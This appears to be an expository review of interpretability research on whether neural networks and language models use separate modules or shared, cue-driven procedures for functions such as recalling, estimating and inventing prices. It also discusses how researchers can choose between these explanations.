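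Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, looked inside three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They used prompts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." In other versions, the second colour was true only in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. They then searched for a small subspace that controlled which colour the model gave.

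A subspace trained on one kind of context also worked on the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the context used in training, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. These models therefore seem to use one common signal to separate what is real from what is only pictured, believed or supposed.

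The components that output the answer are less similar. In each model, the eight heads that did most to output the real colour did not overlap with the eight that did most to output the painting's colour. Here the selector is shared and at least some of the output components are specialised. This is nearly the reverse of the usual procedural explanation, in which a small selector determines how a large shared mechanism runs.

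Another experiment kept the colour the same and changed the operation. The model either reported an object's colour or applied a rule that gave blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time and never changed who received the object. A subspace trained on the rule changed the recipient every time, but also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

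A model can use different directions to retrieve a value and to reason from it, even when the value is the same, although the same neurons may carry both sets of directions. This result comes from one of the few tests that hold the subject matter fixed.

Steele and colleagues stated every colour in the prompt or gave the model enough information to work it out, so their models never had to make up a colour or recall one from training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) does test recall against the prompt. It gives 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and records whether their answers follow the statement or what they learned in training. The answers show which source the model followed, but not whether the two sources use different components.

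### Rough sums and last digits

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses something close to estimation when it does exact addition. The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, also examines these paths.

One path deals with approximate size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals with last digits, so features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer.

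If the combination works roughly like this, the first path can be off by several units without causing a mistake. Any rough total between 90 and 100 would lead to 95. A rough total of 89 would lead to 85, which has the correct last digit but is wrong by ten.

Researchers can change the last digit of the model's answer without changing the rest. In one test, the model was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It does this by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

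By the looser definition used for networks, the digit path could therefore count as a module. But neither path alone can add 36 and 59. For addition, they are two parts of one procedure that run in parallel, much like the motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

Whether *estimating* a sum has its own module depends on what the model does when a user asks for a rough total. It might report the rough path's result, "about 90". In that case, damage to the digit path would spoil only exact sums, while damage to the rough path would spoil both exact sums and estimates. Exact addition would be estimation plus a specialised part. Alternatively, the model might work out 95 and round it, in which case both tasks would need both paths.

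Merullo and colleagues' edited model would be a convenient one to test first. Its arithmetic scores count only exact answers, so they can't show whether it lost the ability to estimate an answer's size, to get the last digits right, or both. Asking it for rough totals would help to separate these possibilities.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the digit features outside explicit sums. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active when it predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement or the next cost in a table. When the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying 9, but other features respond to the coming multiplication and lead it to use the 9 as an intermediate result. The addition features are therefore a shared component whose output the model uses differently in different tasks, as the procedural explanation requires.

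Models may also represent a number's size and its last digit differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) mentions earlier proposals that models represent numbers as points along a line or around a circle of ten. The causal evidence for both was limited. A line is convenient for judging size, and a circle of ten for tracking last digits.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that adds 6 and 8 on several circles at once. On a circle with five positions, 6 falls at 1 and 8 falls at 3, so their sum falls at 4. The sum also falls at 4 on a circle with ten positions. Neither circle distinguishes 14 from 4 or 24, so the model also needs a longer circle or an approximate measure of the sum's size. Goodfire calls this arrangement an addition module, but it is a module for a kind of calculation that both exact answers and estimates could depend on.

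Estimating what kettles cost in an unfamiliar town also takes more than rough addition, because the model has to draw on many prices it has encountered and adjust them for the town. This is closer to the averaging in the café example, and none of these experiments tests it.

### An experiment with all three operations

None of the studies described here compares recall, invention and estimation in one language model using the same subject matter. Kettle prices would suit such a comparison.

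The researchers could train a model on a catalogue of made-up shops in made-up towns, some cheap and some expensive. The catalogue would give the kettle price at most shops but leave it out at a few, so the researchers would know which prices the model could have stored. They could then ask four questions about each town:

- **Recalling:** What does a kettle cost at a shop whose price is in the catalogue?
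- **Estimating:** Roughly what would a kettle cost at a shop whose price is missing?
- **Inventing:** What does a character pay for a kettle in a story set in the town?
- **Testing for hallucination:** What exactly does a kettle cost at the shop whose price is missing?

The model should decline the last question. If it gives a price anyway, the researchers can see whether it produces the false answer with the same components it uses to estimate or invent.

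The questions should have the same layout and end just before the dollar amount, so that differences in format aren't mistaken for differences in operation. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly builds true, false and made-up statements from the same templates. It also separates names that no model should have seen from fictional names that probably appear in training text, such as those of cities in films.

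The researchers should compare the model's output probabilities for estimating and inventing before looking inside it. As in the café example, a random draw from a set of prices could give an invention, and the average of the same set could give an estimate. If the probabilities for the two requests matched in every town, the network's final output would give no reason to think that estimating and inventing were different operations, and the difference would come from how someone used that output.

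If the probabilities differ, the researchers can look for the responsible components by changing the price information and the request separately. To change the price information, they could swap a cheap town for an expensive one in the estimation and invention tasks, and change one shop's stored price in the recall task. Comparing two differently worded recall questions would show how much the components should overlap when the operation is the same.

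Next, the researchers would damage each set of components and test all the operations on new towns. They should give credit for recalled answers within a few dollars, not only exact matches, so that the recall task doesn't require more precision than the estimation task. They should score invented answers on whether they suit the town and whether they vary when the model answers repeatedly.

If invention had its own module, removing those components would make the invented prices unvaried or unsuited to the town, but the model could still recall and estimate prices. If adding a task vector for "make up a price" then restored invention, the damage had probably affected only the selector. If invention and estimation shared machinery, damaging it would make the model ignore the difference between cheap and expensive towns in both its stories and its estimates. Recall might partly survive, because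 a well-learned price need not depend on what is typical of the town.

Training on an artificial catalogue could affect the result. The model might store the made-up shops in a few narrow directions, as OLMo-2 seems to do with rare facts, and recall would then look more separate than it normally is. The researchers would need to repeat the test with real products whose prices the model learned in its original training, even though they would know less about what the model had stored.

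## Whether networks need separate parts for separate functions

A network can use separate modules for separate functions without needing them. For example, the kettle experiment might find that a language model has a separate module for inventing prices, but another model might invent prices equally well without one.

Specialised parts are easy to find in a neural network. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of an image network and still found neurons that responded selectively to faces. The network had learned nothing, so a need to recognise faces can't explain why these neurons formed. Damaging part of a trained network can show that the network uses that part, but to show that a function requires a separate part, researchers have to compare networks that have such a part with similar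 networks that don't, and see which perform better.

### Interference and shared steps

Two tasks interfere when a change that helps one harms the other. Suppose the café store must use the cue for a particular £5 visit, with a single value of β, both to recall that visit and to estimate the price of a future one. With β at 6, it returns £4.95, which is close to the price of the remembered visit but £2.05 above the best estimate. Lowering β to 0 makes it return the best estimate, £2.90, but that is a poor memory of a £5 visit. With β at 2, it returns £3.72, which is too low for the memory and too high for the estimate.

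An engineer could solve this by building two stores, each with its own β. But one store would also work if the user's request could change β or the cue. Interference therefore shows that something has to differ between the tasks, either the components or the procedure. One store can't have two values of β at once, so if someone needs both answers at the same moment, it would have to produce them one after the other or be duplicated.

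Sharing parts is more efficient when two functions have steps in common. Recalling and estimating, for example, both involve matching a cue to the records. Separate stores would each need a copy of the records and would have to learn the matching from their own share of the training examples. A large network has more room for this duplication than a small one, so the balance between sharing and separation depends on the network's size as well as on the tasks.

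### Faces and objects

The best-known example of a network that separated two functions without instruction comes from vision. According to *A tale of two lexica*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether the human brain processes faces separately for computational reasons or through an accident of evolution. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, they trained one network to recognise faces and another, of the same design, to recognise objects. Each did poorly on the other's task. When they trained networks on both tasks, the networks developed separate systems for faces and objects.

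The division was partial. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* explains that the early stages used general machinery for vision and only the final stages were dedicated to faces, so the network had a shared core with specialised parts. A talk abstract listed by World Wide adds that the networks did both tasks well, and that networks trained on food or cars alongside objects separated the tasks less. How far a network separates two tasks can therefore depend on which tasks it learns.

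Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a separate face system is "what an optimized solution looks like". The result shows that a network can perform well with separate systems and that training tends to produce them, but not that a network without them would perform worse. To test that, researchers would have to prevent the separation while training on the same pictures.

The poor scores of the single-task networks don't fill this gap. A network trained on objects never had to tell faces apart, so its training didn't reward learning the features that distinguish them. Its failure suggests that faces and objects need different features, but the same neurons could represent both sets along different directions in activation space. Recognising faces and recognising objects are also the same operation on different subject matter, so even proof that they need separate parts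 would be evidence for vertical modules.

### Specialised experts in transformers

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar division in two language models. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, and the version they used had 16 experts in each expert layer. T5 is an ordinary transformer, so they sorted its MLP neurons into groups after training, without changing the model, and treated the groups as experts.

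Zhang and colleagues tested 576 narrow abilities of three kinds. For 529 of them, a neuron's activity had to indicate which of two meanings a word had in a sentence. Another 39 involved telling true facts from false ones, and eight came from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each ability, they took the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the right answer. They called an expert functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance. The table shows the results for Switch Transformer.

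| Kind of ability | Functional experts | Functional groups when neurons were grouped at random |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Facts | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| Language tasks | 21.9% | 0.3% |

Neurons for the same kind of ability tend to cluster in the same experts. The separation was only partial, since some neurons were good at both facts and language tasks.

The damage experiments support separate modules less than this suggests. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to about 3% of the experts in T5, average accuracy on language tasks fell to roughly chance. But they had chosen experts that predicted answers well across four tasks, and accuracy also fell on five tasks they had not used to choose them. These experts look more like a core that many tasks share than a set of task-specific modules.

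An experiment on Switch Transformer comes closer to testing whether separate parts are necessary. The researchers restricted which experts the last four layers could use, then trained the restricted model further on seven tasks. The unrestricted model had an average score of 73.23. The score rose to 74.45 when the model could use only the experts specialised for each task, and fell to 72.78 when it could use only an equal number of other experts. The drop was small, presumably because the other experts learned to perform the same functions. The gain from using only the specialised experts suggests that specialisation may help a little, but the model could evidently perform the tasks without it.

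Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and recorded when the division of labour settled. The ranking of experts by ability was largely stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. The early division might help the model learn the details, or it might be an arbitrary arrangement that remained because later training created no pressure to change it.

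### Modules produced by sparse connections

Networks can also develop modules because connections are costly. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested this by adding a penalty for large weights:

total loss = error on the tasks + *l* × size of the weights

The number *l* sets the strength of the penalty. The standard penalty is proportional to the size of each weight, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero and leaves a sparse network, one with few active connections. The formula has no term that refers to modules.

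Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It received two binary numbers, *a* and *b*, and had to calculate *a + b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a(a + b)*. The researchers silenced each weight in turn to see how much it mattered to each calculation, then scored the layers for modularity. A weight that matters to only one of the five calculations scores 1, one that matters equally to two scores 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

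At the end of training, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with *l* at 5. The first layer remained much less specialised, so the calculations shared their early steps, as in the networks trained on faces and objects. Penalising the squares of the weights instead, which shrinks them without pushing them all the way to zero, produced less specialised deep layers.

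The researchers then kept at most a quarter of the weights in each layer, choosing those that mattered most to one calculation, and set the rest to zero. For the sparse networks, the reduced network was nearly as accurate as the full one on that calculation but less accurate on the others. The researchers found similar selectivity in networks trained on logical rules or pictures of digits, and in a small transformer.

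However, the task favours modules. The network has to give all five answers at once, each through its own set of output neurons, and it receives no cue to select one calculation. It therefore can't do what the procedural explanation describes, which is to run the same components one way for *ab* and another way for *a*². The networks that Driscoll and colleagues studied received such a cue, and they used one memory ring for two tasks. A fairer test would apply the same penalty to a network that performs one calculation at a time, selected by a cue.

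The accuracy figures are also limited evidence about whether networks need separate parts. Shi and colleagues divide each reduced network's accuracy by that of the full network it came from, so a reduced network can score close to 100% whether the penalty made the full network better or worse.

Their most direct evidence on whether the network needs separate parts comes from *a(a + b)*. The trained network had a set of weights for this calculation, but the researchers could also do it by combining other sets. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, they could use the weights for addition to get 7, then feed 3 and 7 to the weights for multiplication to get 21. Or they could calculate 3² = 9 and 3 × 4 = 12 and add the results. Both routes worked without retraining, and at the two strongest penalties shown, both were at least as accurate as the full network.

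So the network had developed separate weights for *a(a + b)* but did not need them. Without them, the calculation took more than one run through the network, and someone had to pass the intermediate results from one set of weights to the next. A separate part may therefore save time without being necessary. The same could be true of a separate part for estimating prices, if a model can instead recall several prices in turn and average them.

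Another experiment shows both interference and sharing in the same network. Shi and colleagues weighted errors on one calculation five times as heavily as errors on the others.

| Calculation given more weight | Its own accuracy | Average accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| *a + b* | Fell | Fell |
| *ab* | Rose | Rose |
| *a*² | Rose | Fell |
| *b*² | Rose | Fell |
| *a(a + b)* | Rose | Rose |

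Practising *ab* helped the other calculations, while practising *a*² harmed them. The networks that had practised the squares had more conflict between calculations, but their sets of weights were less selective than those of the networks that had practised *ab* or *a(a + b)*. This is at most a hint that conflict alone does not drive separation, because there were only five calculations to compare.

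Separate parts may still help a network learn. Shi and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Wu and colleagues, which reset the weights of trained recurrent networks but kept the pattern of connections that training had produced. Starting from a modular pattern could improve later learning, particularly when the network had little capacity, but a benefit for small networks may not carry over to models with billions of parameters.

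### Imposing separation

If functions need separate parts, forcing a network to separate might improve it. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons in selected layers into clusters and measured how much of the connection strength lay inside them:

clusterability = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights

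With two equal clusters, random weights score about 0.5 and complete separation scores 1. An ordinary network trained to recognise small pictures scored only 0.6, even when an algorithm chose the clusters. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with an extra reward for clusterability, using four clusters.

The reward separated the connections into clusters but did not divide the tasks between them. In the picture network, one cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. But groups of neurons in an ordinary network also specialised in kinds of picture. When the researchers trained the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised in any type of question, with or without the reward.

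Two clusters with no connections between them can each do part of every task, and a later layer can combine their results. These clusters are wired separately, but they are not modules in the sense used here, because damage to either one would affect all the tasks.

The reward made circuits smaller. For each kind of picture, the researchers removed the connections that contributed nothing and counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average than the clustered network's. The reward acted directly on only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters, so losing those connections can't explain the difference. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they aren't evidence that the network works better.

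Separation had mixed effects on performance. A small transformer learned perfectly to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, even with its clusters completely separated. The clustered version of Gemma did worse than the ordinary one. Golechha and colleagues conclude that separation did not reduce overall performance in the cases they studied, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemma result. None of these results suggests that a lack of separation had limited the networks' performance.

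*EMO* (2026) describes a gentler way to encourage modules to form in a mixture-of-experts language model. During training, all tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool. Groups of experts came to specialise in broad subjects and abilities, although nobody labelled the documents. The full model performed as well as standard mixture-of-experts models, and small groups of experts still worked well after the researchers removed the rest.

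Performance held steady, so this extra separation was neither harmful nor necessary. It is also unlikely to separate recalling from estimating. For example, a kettle reviewer might quote a price in one sentence and guess one in another, and the rule would send both sentences to the same pool of experts.

### The prediction that language models will have to be modular

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024, first posted in 2023), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues made the best-known claim that language models need separate parts. They distinguish formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language in the world. Writing "the dogs are asleep" instead of "the dogs is asleep" takes formal competence. Functional competence draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding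 other people.

In the human brain, language and tasks such as arithmetic rely on different systems. The language network responds when people read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow computer code. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models that succeed at real-life language use "will need to be *modular*" in the same way. Engineers could build the division in, for example by connecting a model to a calculator, or it could emerge in training.

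Part of their case was that models had nearly mastered formal competence but had only patchy functional competence. GPT-4, for example, could do arithmetic with small numbers but not large ones. That argument is much weaker now. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) lists Mathematical Olympiad problems among the things neural networks can solve.

The evidence is mixed on whether these more capable models are modular. Han and colleagues found that language tasks share few of their most important neurons with reasoning tasks, which fits the prediction of modularity. But when Hanna and colleagues compared connections instead of neurons, the linguistic tasks hardly formed a group.

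Even a clear division between language and reasoning would not show that models need it. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without modules could in principle behave the same way, though they recommend building in modules as perhaps the safest route to humanlike language use. None of the studies described here compares a capable model that separates language from reasoning with an equally large one that does not. The prediction that capable models would develop some separation has held up fairly well, but the claim that they must do so is still a conjecture based on how the brain is organized.

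### One learning rule, many possible mechanisms

On the other hand, a language model learns grammar, facts and arithmetic by the same method, which might seem to suggest that it must be a single mechanism.

The method is gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the training program measures the error in the network's outputs and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Rothschild points out that this one method now works for very different problems. A language model learns to predict missing words, an image generator learns to predict the noise added to a picture, and a chess program learns to predict how promising a position is. He takes this as support for a modest associationism, the view that minds learn every subject through the same basic process of gradually adjusting associations in response to experience.

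Rothschild distinguishes slow learning during training from the fast processing that the trained network does afterwards. He argues that the processing need not resemble the learning that produced it, so he does not conclude that the trained system is one simple mechanism. One learning procedure could produce a single mechanism or many separate ones, just as a carver can use one chisel to make a bowl or a set of chess pieces.

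The experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this. Their networks all had the same design, learned the same five calculations and used gradient descent, but changing the penalty made the deepest hidden layer much more specialised. The design of a network matters too. Rothschild gives the example of convolutional networks, which have to use the same procedure on every small area of a picture, whatever the learning rule.

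Rothschild also leaves open how much of a mind is specialised for particular subjects, such as number or other people's actions. A general learning rule could operate on a system that already has specialised structure. On this point he is more cautious than a strong empiricist. He and Buckner both think that deep learning supports general-purpose learning, but Rothschild denies that a general learning rule makes the whole system general-purpose.

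We also can't infer from a network's separate parts that it learned with separate rules or started with those parts in place. Kanwisher told MIT News that the researchers "didn't build anything face-ish" into their network, but it developed a face system. A language model could likewise acquire a module for recalling prices just by learning to predict the next word.

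## Choosing between a modular and a procedural explanation

Two networks can do the same task equally well in different ways. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A conclusion about one language model may therefore not hold for another. To choose between explanations of one network, researchers can ask how well each predicts the effects of new interventions, whether its steps match the network's, how short it is and whether it suits their purpose.

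### Predicting new interventions

Predicting the result of an untried intervention is a harder test of an explanation than fitting the experiments used to build it, which any explanation will do. Suppose ablating a group of neurons ruined a model's recall of kettle prices. A researcher could easily call that group the recall module afterwards, but would find it harder to predict what happens when the same group is ablated while the model estimates prices in a new town.

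The new interventions should be of a different kind, because repeating the same intervention on new questions can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons that mattered when a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions the reduction was 24%. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed this steady signal, but there is no sign that it supplied the name of any particular capital. Someone who saw only the zeroing results could therefore mistake these neurons for a small module that recalls capitals.

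An explanation can also fail on a slightly different version of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants in three models, and the circuit for one variant often failed to account for the model's behaviour on the other.

Writing predictions down in advance helps. For seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues did this. One kind of claim was that a set of at most two attention heads carries the answer, so copying those heads' activity from another prompt usually changes the model's answer to the one for that prompt. They also predicted a range for how many interventions they would need to establish each claim. They established 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the predicted range.

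The number of interventions needed rises steeply as a result gets closer to the threshold. In He and colleagues' audits, halving the gap between a group's success rate and the threshold roughly quadrupled the number needed. The same should apply when testing whether damage spares a function. If a loss of less than 5 points counts as sparing it, confirming this would take about 64 times as many trials for a true loss of 4.5 points as for a loss of 1 point.

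The most useful interventions for choosing between a modular and a procedural explanation are those for which the two predict different results, such as inserting a cue by hand after damaging the network.

### Matching the steps of an algorithm

Researchers can also write an explanation as an algorithm and check whether the network goes through the same steps. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*).

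The usual check is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that copies activity from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Take a model that adds up these two receipts:

| | Kettle | Toaster | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base receipt | $42 | $30 | $5 | $77 |
| Source receipt | $20 | $10 | $8 | $38 |

Suppose a model adds the prices of a kettle ($42), a toaster ($30) and delivery ($5). It might add the kettle and the toaster first, or it might start with the toaster and delivery. The total is $77 either way. To test which subtotal the model computes, a researcher runs it again with prices of $20, $10 and $8, then copies the activity of a few neurons from this source run into the original, or base, run. If those neurons hold the subtotal for the kettle and the toaster, that subtotal becomes $30 and the answer becomes $35. If they hold the subtotal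 for the toaster and delivery, it becomes $18 and the answer becomes $60. An answer of $38 would suggest that they hold the finished total. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts.

A researcher can use the same method to compare recalling with estimating. The researcher first finds the neurons that hold the looked-up price during recall. Copying their values from a question about a $25 kettle into one about a $42 kettle should change the answer from $42 to $25. The researcher then copies the same neurons' values from an estimation question normally answered $30 into one normally answered $45. The second answer should change to $30 if the two functions share these neurons, and stay at $45 if estimation has its own module. The neurons must come from an early enough step, because two separate modules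 could both send their finished dollar amounts through the same final neurons.

Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define degrees of match. In one example, an algorithm can only add multiples of ten. It treats 36 + 59 as 30 + 50 and gets 80, while the true sum of 95 rounds down to 90. It is wrong by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens 45% of the time, so its average error is 4.5. Researchers still have to decide how much error to accept.

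A network can get a perfect score for matching an algorithm that it doesn't use. To find the value of a step in an algorithm, researchers often use a map that converts the network's activity into new variables, as Saha and colleagues did in their search for modules made of directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network will match any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. When they used such maps on language models with random, untrained weights, the models scored 100% for matching an algorithm that completes sentences like "Robert gave a ring to". Untrained models can't do this task, so the score must have come from the map.

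Linear maps avoid the problem but can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, but they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on. A sensible check is therefore to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, where a map of the same complexity should do much worse.

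### Counting the entries in a description

Suppose recalling, inventing and estimating prices each use 100 components, and 80 of these are common to all three. Listing the components for each function separately takes 300 entries. Listing the common ones once takes 80 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 140. For three functions with *n* components each, of which *c* are common to all three:

separate lists = 3*n*

core plus specialised parts = *c* + 3(*n* − *c*) = 3*n* − 2*c*

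Each common component saves two entries. If there are none, the two descriptions are equally long.

Each entry must also describe what the component does, which can cancel the saving. If the 80 common components do something different for each function, and nothing explains how they change, each needs three entries, and the total is again 3 × 80 + 60 = 300. But if one cue per function explains how all 80 change, only three entries are added, for a total of 80 + 60 + 3 = 143. This is why a single task vector that redirects many heads helps the procedural explanation so much.

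The shorter description is better only if it predicts the effects of interventions equally well. A description that listed only the 80 common components would be shorter still, but it would not predict that ablating the 20 recall components harms recall. A modular theorist might defend a longer description by claiming that each of the 80 common components contains separate directions for recalling, inventing and estimating, which brings the total back to 300 entries. Researchers could test this claim by removing sets of directions in 20 new experiments. The extra entries would be justified if the 300-entry description predicted 18 of the results and the 140-entry description predicted 11, but not if both predicted 18.

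Parts that a description calls specialised may also not be specialised. Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits, made of heads and whole MLP blocks, into a shared core and the components that belonged to only one of the two tasks. Ablating the core caused the largest loss on every task except addition. Ablating the components found in only one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least about as much as that task. But ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. "A core with specialised parts" is thus a good description of addition in these models. For the other five tasks, listing specialised parts makes the description longer without helping to predict which task will fail.

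### Fitting the explanation to its purpose

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the idea that a network has one true division into parts. The paper recommends judging a division by how well it helps researchers understand the network, predict its behavior and intervene on it, which depends on what they are trying to do.

An engineer who wants to stop a model from making up prices may accept a two-point drop in recall accuracy. If ablating a few neurons fixes the problem within that limit, the modular explanation is enough for this purpose, even if inventing and recalling share all their other components. Someone who wants to predict how damage to other parts of the network will affect recall also needs to know about the shared components.

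Successful control does not reveal the mechanism, though. The engineer could also delete every price that isn't on an approved list. This would stop the inventions and leave recall unharmed, but it would show nothing about how the model works. Failure does not prove that the functions are inseparable either, because the method may be too coarse. Li and Subramani warn that editing whole weight matrices may harm other abilities that depend on the same matrices. They think this risk is lower for methods that change directions in a model's activity.

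### When several explanations fit

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all its rivals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could calculate XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check each input in turn to see whether it is the only 1.

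One study searched a network for circuits that calculate XOR and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange scores, including matches for both algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

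As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four functions, so learning many tasks might also reduce the number in language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from such tiny networks may not apply to language models.

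Some language models have interchangeable groups of neurons. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He then copied the activity of 12 neurons from a run in which the model only had to name the country into its run on the full question. This changed the model's preferred answer from the final one (Paris) to the intermediate one (France) in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each make the change alone.

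*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Components' contributions add up, and different sets of components can reach nearly the same total. If five components contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 5 can come from 1 + 4, 2 + 3 or 5 alone. A large network has so many possible sets that near matches are inevitable, and a small difference in the total won't change the model's answer if that answer scores well above the alternatives.

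If recalling and estimating each have several valid circuits, a single measurement of the overlap between their circuits is unreliable, because the two circuits a search finds might share most of their components or almost none. Researchers should therefore search for each function several times and compare the overlap between functions with the overlap between repeated searches for the same function.

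Researchers can also test whether different circuits do different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which the models had to continue with D. They used tokens ranging from rare to common and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most kinds of token were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

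Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt under one cue and to answer from a memorised list under another. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuits differed in their parts and in what they could do. Copying from a prompt and recalling from training can therefore have separate modules, at least in small networks trained only for those two tasks.

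Researchers can sometimes classify a network even when several explanations fit the data. If all of them are procedural, researchers can call the network procedural without knowing which one is correct. If some are modular and others procedural, they need another test, perhaps with a new kind of measurement. He and colleagues built two small systems that respond to every input with the same probabilities, although one has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain. Recording only the responses cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run, but also recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 favoring one system over the other after about 17 trials.

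### Do the two explanations compete?

The modular explanation is about which components perform each function, while the procedural explanation is also about how they perform it. The two might therefore seem to answer different questions. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. At the computational level, recalling and estimating differ in what counts as a right answer. The algorithmic level covers the steps that produce each answer, and the implementational level covers the parts that carry out those steps, though steps and parts can vary independently.

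| | Same steps | Different steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same components | One lookup mechanism recalls the price of a kettle, then of a toaster | One store uses a single lookup to recall and several to invent |
| Different components | Two heads perform the same kind of lookup, each with its own weights | One part looks up prices and another generates them |

The modular and procedural explanations conflict on the points in this table, and experiments on the network's components can settle them. Evidence that two functions take different steps is compatible with both explanations.

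Part of the dispute may still be about words. As Williams and colleagues explain, philosophers define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. If the phenomenon is answering questions about prices, a network may have one mechanism, with a few parts that matter only for estimates. If recalling and estimating count as two phenomena, the same network has two mechanisms with many parts in common. Both descriptions predict the same effects of damage, so no experiment could choose between them. (Camillo's distinction between a mechanism that constitutes remembering and one that merely feeds it is different, because it does affect what damage should do.)

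Researchers can also easily mistake a list of phenomena for a list of parts. Bechtel (2008), in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Psychology*, describes how psychologists divided memory into types, such as short-term and long-term memory, or memory for events and for facts. These divisions classify what people can do but don't identify the operations that make it possible. Similarly, calling a group of neurons a "recall module" only classifies what the network can do, unless researchers can say what operation those neurons perform.

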